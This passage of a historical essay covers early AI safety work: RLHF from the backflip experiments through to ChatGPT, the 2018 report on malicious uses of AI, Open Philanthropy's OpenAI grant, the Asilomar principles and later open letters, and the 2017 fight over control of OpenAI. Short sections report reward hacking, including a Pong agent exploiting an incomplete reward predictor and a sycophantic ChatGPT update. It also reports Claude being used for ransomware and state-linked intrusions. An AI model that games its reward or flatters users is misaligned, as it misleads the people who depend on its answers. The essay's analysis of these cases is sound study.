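2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give scores that match the person's choices.
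4. The first program practises by trial and error, with the predictor's scores as its reward.
5. The person compares clips of the new behaviour, and the predictor improves along with the program.

The predictor's scores are linked to the choices by a formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores it gives to clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

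If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the chance here to about 71 percent.

Contractors who knew nothing about the method took three to five seconds over each comparison. The researchers used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1 percent of what the program did. At the American minimum wage, the labour for 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, not much more than the $25 cost of computing.

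On eight robotics tasks, the new method came close to the results of ordinary training with the true score after 700 comparisons. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games that DeepMind's 2013 program had played, where the method usually learned a good deal but often fell short of ordinary training. It did better than ordinary training at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. At Q*bert, it never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is confusing to watch.

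The most striking result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, and no one had to define a backflip mathematically. But in this case the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and they knew what the method needed.

In one test, they stopped collecting human feedback early and trained the predictor only on clips from the beginning. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, so the program could get high scores from it without winning points.

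### From backflips to chatbots

The method turned out to suit language even better than robots, because a good answer is as hard to define as a good backflip and people can compare two answers on a screen. OpenAI's researchers used it to train models to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. People preferred the answers of one of the 2022 models to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT. Anthropic, which Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found, published a similar paper about its own assistant in 2022. Its authors included Tom Brown, who had also worked on the backflips, as well as Amodei and Olah.

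The main limitation, present from the start, was that the predictor learns what people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods of this kind, notes that the formula assumes no knowledge of how irrational or biased the judges are, which could lead to poor guesses about what they want. For example, if people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, a chatbot will learn to sound confident.

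In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. This was a mild form of reward hacking, a problem OpenAI had studied as much as any company.

Another difficulty is that people can judge a backflip in two seconds but not a thousand-page computer program. As AI takes on work that its judges don't understand, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. Researchers have tried having one AI help people check another, which is useful only if the helper is reliable.

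The method was a success for safety research, but a mixed one. It made language models much better at doing what people asked, which also made them worth paying for, so a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to develop it.

### What criminals and governments might do with AI

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) described another hypothetical cleaning robot, this one carrying a bomb. The robot slips into a German ministry among identical machines, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. The scenario involves no malfunction, because the robot does exactly what its owner wants.

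The report had 26 authors and came out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Seven worked at Bostrom's institute, four at the Cambridge centre and three at OpenAI. Others came from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Endgame and a Washington think tank. The report covered only AI that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and left out accidents and the danger of companies racing one another.

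Their main argument is about the cost of labour. A criminal can send the same clumsy email to a million people and hope that a few fall for it. Or he can study one person, pretend to be her colleague and write something she will believe, which works far better but takes skill and time. If AI does the research and the writing, he can deceive many people this way, perhaps without speaking their language.

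Brundage and colleagues applied this idea to three areas. In digital security, they expected tailored deception and automated searches for software flaws. In physical security, they worried about cheap drones and swarms too large for any team of people to steer. Political security covered mass surveillance, fake videos of leaders and propaganda aimed at individual voters. They were most concerned about authoritarian states, but thought democracies might also find it harder to have truthful public debates.

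They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse.
- Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

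These recommendations were sensible but rather mild, and anyone could have claimed to follow them without changing much. The suggestions for further study were more specific, and included assessing the risks of research before publishing it and giving people access to a system through a central service. OpenAI did both within a few years.

The report also complicates Altman's hope that many AIs would protect people from a few bad ones. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that Google's spam filter works well partly because Google learns from so many users' email. Defence may therefore be easier for a few large companies than for people protecting themselves separately, although a break-in at one of them would do more damage.

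In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* identified no publicly documented attack that used AI. It predicted, among other things, that criminals would use AI to estimate how much a victim could pay and to talk to people whose data they were holding to ransom. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, analyse their finances to decide how much to demand, and write the ransom notes. That November, it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded.

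Brundage and colleagues also predicted that people would use synthetic voices to impersonate others. In June 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to foreign ministers.

The report's record is fairly good, but the two hacking cases came more than seven years after it, not within five. The evidence for them comes from Anthropic, two of whose founders, Amodei and Jack Clark, co-wrote the report. Any list of a few dozen possible crimes would also include some that later happened. Brundage and colleagues said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Their point about labour has held up better than their stories about robots, since Claude provided cheap skilled work in both hacking cases.

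### Berkeley's new centre and OpenAI's $30 million

Open Philanthropy had contributed to the institute's grants in 2015. By 2017 it was spending much larger sums of its own.

In August 2016, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy over five years. This was about sixteen times his grant from the Future of Life Institute and nearly as much as that institute's 37 awards combined. According to Good Ventures, the aim was to help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier to enter. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) lists colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan and mentions further funding from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

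The centre continued Russell's work on machines that infer people's values from their behaviour. He said in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values* that having designers specify the values instead "would probably be a disaster".

The next large grant was more controversial. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

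Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on this partnership rather than on what the money would pay for. It believed leading AI companies would strongly affect how safely the technology developed. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were both aiming at very powerful AI and clearly good enough to matter. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This helps explain why Yudkowsky's institute received one eighth as much that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

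Open Philanthropy's reasoning was similar to Altman's in May 2015. Altman wanted to build AI because others would, and Open Philanthropy wanted to fund someone building it in order to influence how it was done. Either argument could be right, but most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to speed up something it considered dangerous in return for one board seat, which would give it little influence if the other directors disagreed.

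Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, and listed Alexander's essay among its sources. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had begun to say it might need to keep some things secret.

At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

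Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this. The advisory roles may matter more than the living arrangements, which attract the most attention, because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories were important, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, which received the grant. The judgment may still have been right, since most AI researchers in 2017 would have ranked OpenAI near the top. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including such disclosures in its public explanations of grants and removed most of the old ones.

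### Whether future dangers crowded out present ones

In the same month that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, attacked the whole conversation about AI safety in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and that the hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant the racism and sexism that people were building into software that sorts and judges others. A month earlier, ProPublica had reported that a program used in Florida wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

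Crawford thought that which AI dangers people chose to worry about depended on who they were. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices belonged to "affluent white men", who might have nothing to fear except a machine at the top of the food chain, but that for people who already faced discrimination, "the threats are here". That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) made a similar argument about distraction in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in the journal *Nature*.

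She was right about who was speaking. The five people Altman had proposed to decide what was good for the world were all rich men. This is a reason to look for dangers they might have missed, but it isn't evidence that the dangers they named are imaginary.

Whether concern about existential risk crowds out concern about AI's immediate harms is partly a question of fact. Crawford's case is weaker on money, because Open Philanthropy had set these funds aside for global catastrophes and would probably have spent them on pandemics or a similar risk instead. The case is more plausible on public attention, since newspapers have limited space. But in survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with over 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms. The experiments don't show how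 ministers and editors spend their time, which was Crawford's main concern.

Amodei and colleagues could offer a different reply. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy, and some of the problems they described are the same as Crawford's. A speech recogniser that learns from one group's accents and fails with another's is unfair, and its failure is also an example of distributional shift.

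The overlap is only partial, however. An accident in their sense is an outcome the designer didn't intend. If a company knows that its program treats black defendants unfairly and keeps selling it, the harm is not an accident in this sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for gaps in the existing framework.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition that would make much of the quarrel unnecessary. It defines AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which includes work on bias as well as extinction. They favour this definition but acknowledge that many people in the field don't use the term that way. A shared name would not settle who gets funding, but it might make it harder for researchers to dismiss half the subject as someone else's concern.

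### A small community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher trained in information studies, and her co-authors examine how people worried about advanced AI became a field. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its members sustain it through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's book in a university club, take a job at an AI company because of it, and rely on the community's forums to judge which research is worthwhile.

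Much of their evidence comes from later years, when far more money was available, but the early papers fit the description well. Amodei had ties to Open Philanthropy, Google, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. Christiano received money from the Future of Life Institute, worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI. Steinhardt also received a grant from the institute, and wrote about both accidents and misuse.

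Such overlap is normal in a new field, where there are few people to choose from, and it is efficient because those people already trust one another. But friends are not the best judges of one another's work, and an idea can look well supported because the same dozen people keep repeating it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

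But the community may be less uniform than it looks. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the idea that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals.

Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power”*, argue more broadly that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ends by listing related subjects that deserve attention: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The list does not include the question of who should own the most capable AI. Half the paper's authors worked for Google, but they may have left the question out without being told to, because it isn't a machine-learning problem and they were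 writing for machine-learning researchers.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Some of this research would almost certainly have happened without the new organisations. Researchers had been training machines with human ratings for years, and Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from work published in 2012 and 2014. They added evidence that it could work with modern neural networks using a practical amount of human feedback. Once language models were good enough to sell, some company would have wanted to make them follow instructions, and would probably have found a similar method.

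*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a harder case. Google employed half of its authors, so it didn't depend on OpenAI. But the subject was still slightly embarrassing in 2016, and a list of unsolved problems had no obvious commercial purpose. The institute's letter and grants probably made the paper easier to write and for others to take seriously. The Berkeley centre might also have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy, since Russell already had the ideas but needed funding.

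People have argued most about the $30 million. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter, who had looked at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, was virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the money. This must be right, because OpenAI was already more than a year old by then. The commenter thought it would probably have run short of money earlier and turned to investors before 2019.

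Another commenter replied that research is partly luck, like paying $1 million per draw from an urn in which one ball in a hundred wins. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, it would have a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one winner. Another $30 million would raise that to 73 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and a former board member of another AI laboratory objected that investors will often pay for a good story and modest progress. But if the urn is even roughly the right picture, the money that bought Open Philanthropy a board seat also made OpenAI somewhat more likely to build the technology that the board was supposed to oversee.

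## The Asilomar principles of 2017 and their later use

By 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google could publish papers on AI safety without embarrassment, but their employers had not agreed on common rules. That January the Future of Life Institute brought many of them to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where they approved 23 principles for developing AI. Six years later the institute quoted one of the principles in a letter asking the companies to stop training more powerful models.

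### The guests at Asilomar

The conference was a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. It ran from 5 to 8 January, straight after a workshop for the institute's grant winners. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 160 attendees, including Altman, Sutskever and Amodei from OpenAI, Hassabis and Legg from DeepMind, and Yann LeCun from Facebook. The list also includes Musk, who helped to pay for the event, and Larry Page, who by Musk's account was no longer speaking to him.

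The organisers again began with jobs and the economy, and left superintelligence until Saturday afternoon. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness a year earlier, attended and described the conference in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He joked that the programme gave everyone the excuse of telling their friends they had come to hear about Go players losing their jobs to computers. One speaker described a young researcher who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

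Alexander thought the event was very good at persuading researchers that their colleagues took the subject seriously, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

### The precedent of 1975

Asilomar was already famous for a meeting about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed putting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about what such experiments might produce. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to halt the research until people understood the hazards better, and they did so voluntarily.

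In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar to decide how to resume their research. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and the following year the US National Institutes of Health made these a condition of its funding. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) tells this history as part of a critique of the AI conference.

People worried about AI liked the precedent of the 1975 meeting, probably because scientists had noticed a danger early, stopped work, written their own rules and avoided strict laws. Katja Grace, one of the Future of Life Institute's grant winners, had written a case study of the meeting in 2015 for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

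The comparison is weak, though. The biologists had stopped their experiments before they met, but the AI companies did not stop theirs. The biologists also had particular experiments in mind and knew roughly how to contain them, whereas nobody in 2017 could write laboratory rules for a superintelligence. And a biologist who broke the rules could lose public funding, while Google and Facebook paid for their own research.

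Berg thought the approach depended on who employed the scientists. In 2008 he wrote that researchers from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on rules as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late". When many of the original organisers met again in 2000, those present agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited even genetics, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

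### From a long list to 23 principles

Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and their guests produced the text:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the benefits and dangers of AI and made a long list of opinions about how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a draft set of principles.
3. Before the conference, they surveyed the guests, who suggested changes and additions, and then revised the draft heavily.
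4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They improved some principles, added several new ones, and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one.
5. The organisers surveyed all the guests on every version. Each of the 23 principles in the final list had the support of at least 90 percent.

If all 160 or so guests voted, fewer than 20 objectors could keep a principle off the list. A principle that Google's staff strongly disliked, for example, would have had trouble passing, as would one that offended the people from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. The procedure was good at finding wording that nearly everyone could accept, but it could not show that they understood it the same way.

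Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. At his table, a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the group to what seemed the obvious answers, but his girlfriend told him that people at other tables nearly fought. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who also attended, said the participants were trying to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

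### What the guests agreed to

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles under three headings. The five under "Research Issues" cover the purpose and funding of AI research and cooperation between researchers. The thirteen under "Ethics and Values" cover subjects such as safety, privacy, the use of AI in courts, and weapons. The five under "Longer-term Issues" contain the strongest language. Under these, AI that can repeatedly improve itself "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", and superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle on superintelligence thus addresses the concentration of power, which the institute's 2015 letter barely mentioned.

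The principle on race avoidance reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It addresses a danger Bostrom had described in 2016, that close rivals would skip safety work to win. But companies can still race under the principle if they keep to safety standards, and in 2017 there were no agreed standards. Several guests were also worried about races between countries. Alexander wrote that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, and he asked any who read his blog to get in touch.

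The guests agreed to a principle called "capability caution", which was to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and then said this one bothered him. As a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, but he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI was coming soon, which would distract people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted to go further and assume that AI would become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

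Weld was right that the principle warns against assuming that AI will stop improving, but not against assuming that it won't. He and Yampolskiy could still both sign it, although they disagreed about nearly all of its implications.

The principle that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" is close to what OpenAI's founders had announced in 2015, but without their qualification about safety. It also leaves out how to do this. Altman could take it to mean that everyone should have powerful AI, while someone who agreed with Alexander could think it meant that a few careful developers should share the medicines and money that AI produced. Yoshua Bengio thought sharing the benefits would also make AI safer, because people were more likely to misuse AI in societies with a lot of violence and inequality.

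The weapons principle, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", is milder than the 2015 letter, whose signatories asked for a ban. The principle doesn't specify who should avoid the race or how. One country could build as many of these weapons as it wanted without breaking the principle, as long as no other country tried to catch up.

### Signatures and influence

Over 1,500 people soon signed the principles, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*. The total has since reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Among the signatories are Sutskever and Amodei, who were both at OpenAI when they signed, Hassabis of DeepMind, LeCun of Facebook, and Musk. The principles required nothing of companies, and few later documents have had the support of so many rival ones.

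The clearest official endorsement came from California. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, proposed a resolution in 2018 because he expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", as he told Techwire. Both houses passed it with no votes against. The California Legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), only expresses "support" for the principles as "guiding values". The Future of Life Institute called this historic, but acknowledged in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

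Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement in 2023. The Assembly passed an almost identical resolution by 74 votes to 0, but the last action listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is a referral to a Senate committee on 23 August. On the same day the state filed another resolution, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), which endorsed the Biden administration's AI principles instead.

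*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the renewal, lists no organisation as supporting or opposing it. Some companies would probably have taken a position if they had expected the principles to affect their business. The committee's staff also wrote that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits.

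The influence of the Asilomar principles on other lists is harder to measure. Blue and Hogan dislike the principles but accept that they helped to set the agenda for later ones, citing a 2020 comparison by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. The Asilomar list may also have influenced the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Similar wording would not prove this, because the institute had built its list from earlier reports, and anyone who read the same reports might have written something similar.

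A company's endorsement also does not show that its behaviour changed. Blue and Hogan mention a review of 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which concluded that competition and secrecy in practice undermine principles such as fairness and transparency.

### Vague, unenforceable and written by insiders

Bill Hibbard, who had argued for transparency in AI the year before, objected to the principles almost at once. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems* (Hibbard, 2017), he cited the principle that powerful AI should improve the processes on which a healthy society depends. People disagree about what a healthy society is, so somebody has to interpret the principle. Hibbard wrote that without transparency the public would have to trust "technology elites" to do so, and that history has many examples of such trust going wrong.

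Blue and Hogan also found gaps in the text. The privacy principle gives people rights over "the data they generate", which may leave out data that others collect about them. If so, a company could respect the principle and still build a detailed profile of someone from other sources.

Blue and Hogan object mainly to who took part. The institute chose the guests, many of whom had a financial interest in AI, and the public saw the principles only after the guests had approved them. They list well-known critics of the industry who were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender.

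Blue and Hogan overstate their case against the conference in places. They put attendance at over 1,000, and they name Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, although Conn lists her in the group photograph. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had recently complained that talk of superintelligence was distracting people from present harms, both spoke at the conference. So did Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan also describe the conference as focused on doomsday speculation, but only five of the 23 principles are about the long term.

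After it published the principles, the institute invited public discussion and interviewed researchers who had reservations, such as Weld. This was useful but too late to change the text. The critics who attended the conference could suggest new principles, but they were a small minority, and under the 90 percent rule they could block a principle but not keep one on the list.

A better defence of the principles is that they were not meant to work as laws. In 2015 many researchers were still nervous about mentioning superintelligence. By 2017 the heads of rival laboratories had signed a document calling for "planning and mitigation efforts" against existential risks, and people who later wanted stricter rules could quote it.

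### From consensus to confrontation

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who invented Ethereum, a platform for digital money and contracts, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. He had attended the Asilomar conference. His gift was more than 60 times the size of Musk's in 2015, so the institute no longer depended on Musk or anyone else with an AI company.

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", and said that this was not happening. Some of the companies' leaders had themselves signed the Asilomar principles.

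No leading company paused. Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI donor who had been at Asilomar, called it virtue signalling. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. Musk signed the letter, but he had just founded his own AI company and had not yet announced it, according to AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

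Two months later Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* records. The statement was alarming but committed them to nothing. Company leaders seem to have been more willing to endorse a very serious warning than a modest delay.

The institute's demands then became much stronger:

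| Date | Document | Main demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Shared values for people developing AI | 5,720 |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Over 106,000 |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Similar ban, compulsory safety tests, criminal liability for executives | Over 1 million |

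The two conditions in the 2025 statement are a broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". The guests at Asilomar had assumed that somebody might build superintelligence and had agreed only on whom it should benefit. By 2025 the institute wanted nobody to build it without the public's agreement. This partly answers Blue and Hogan's complaint that the public had no say, although the signatories left open how to measure public agreement.

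The signatories had also changed. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2025 statement, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. One OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, signed, but the AI companies did not support a ban. Backers of the 2026 declaration included a teachers' union, an association of Christian leaders and a group of progressive Democrats. These signatures are poor evidence of what experts think, but they may matter more to a politician than those of the 1,797 researchers who endorsed the Asilomar principles.

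The institute later took a stricter view of developers' responsibility than the 2017 principles did. In 2017 the guests at Asilomar described the builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, with an "opportunity to shape those implications". In 2026 the institute wanted executives to face criminal charges if they built prohibited systems or caused catastrophic harm.

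Buterin's money made this change easier, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The institute had the money for almost two years before it called for a pause, which it did only after OpenAI had released a much more capable model.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

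This goes further than the principle on race avoidance, which Amodei and Musk had both signed. The guests at Asilomar wanted companies to avoid cutting corners, while Amodei thought the speed itself was a problem. But Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can do that alone, but coordinating the pace requires rivals to agree. Mark Zuckerberg soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The signatories of 2017 had promised to "actively cooperate", but nine years later the leading companies still had no agreement to do so.

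Even if the companies reached an agreement, the institute would not be satisfied, because the companies would still be setting their own pace and could change it whenever they liked. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

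## The dispute over OpenAI's founding purpose, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI's founders set the laboratory up as a nonprofit that nobody owned, intending to offer the public a firmer commitment than a company's internal policy. Less than two years later, they were negotiating over a for-profit company and who would control it. Musk left soon after the talks failed, and in 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, spent weeks hearing about them.

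### Why OpenAI needed more computers

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters mattered less than ideas, but by June 2017 he had changed his mind. A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments side by side, so a university could still run any single experiment that Google could. Then researchers learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, which let them run experiments 100 times as large in about the same time. In an email that OpenAI published in December 2024, Sutskever estimated that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He thought the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

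OpenAI was seeing this in its own work on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Each experiment on a simplified one-on-one version already took more than 1,000 processor cores, and experiments on the full game would need to be at least ten times larger.

On 12 July Sutskever said he wanted 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, as soon as possible. OpenAI had 600, and he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. The 5,000 would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would have to grow exponentially after that, though he believed the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in total. Musk was then giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter in cash, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued in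 January 2026.

Sutskever was right about the direction but far too optimistic about the details, expecting robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. By the end of 2024, Microsoft alone had agreed to invest $13.75 billion in OpenAI, but nobody had built AGI.

His argument also depended on OpenAI's purpose. Donations could have funded a laboratory that wanted to study safety or advise governments. But the first item on Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed was to have "the best AI results each year", and a nonprofit could hardly outspend Google.

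### Six weeks of bargaining

Musk seems to have accepted this. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project, with two question marks for the date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one game. That night Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

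The founders then spent six weeks arguing about who would own and run the company. Zilis wrote on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. According to OpenAI, he also insisted on being chief executive and said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

OpenAI's summary of Musk's demands is harsher than the email it is based on. OpenAI quotes him as writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but leaves out the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors, with three for the other founders, and expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

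However, Musk also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked new directors, so Musk could have kept his control from shrinking.

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

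Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but he had also said that he hated being a chief executive and needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, and they thought it would be a mistake to build a company that would let Musk create one himself.

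They had doubts about Altman too. They could not understand why he also wanted to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that they had not raised the question of control earlier because they hoped to make money within two or three years. OpenAI published this even though it embarrassed Altman and Brockman, which makes it more believable than a flattering document would be.

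Musk replied nine minutes later and told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### What Brockman wrote in private

During the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal files, which they call a diary. OpenAI's published emails don't include these files, but the U.S. District Court quotes them at length in its order. In September 2017 Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

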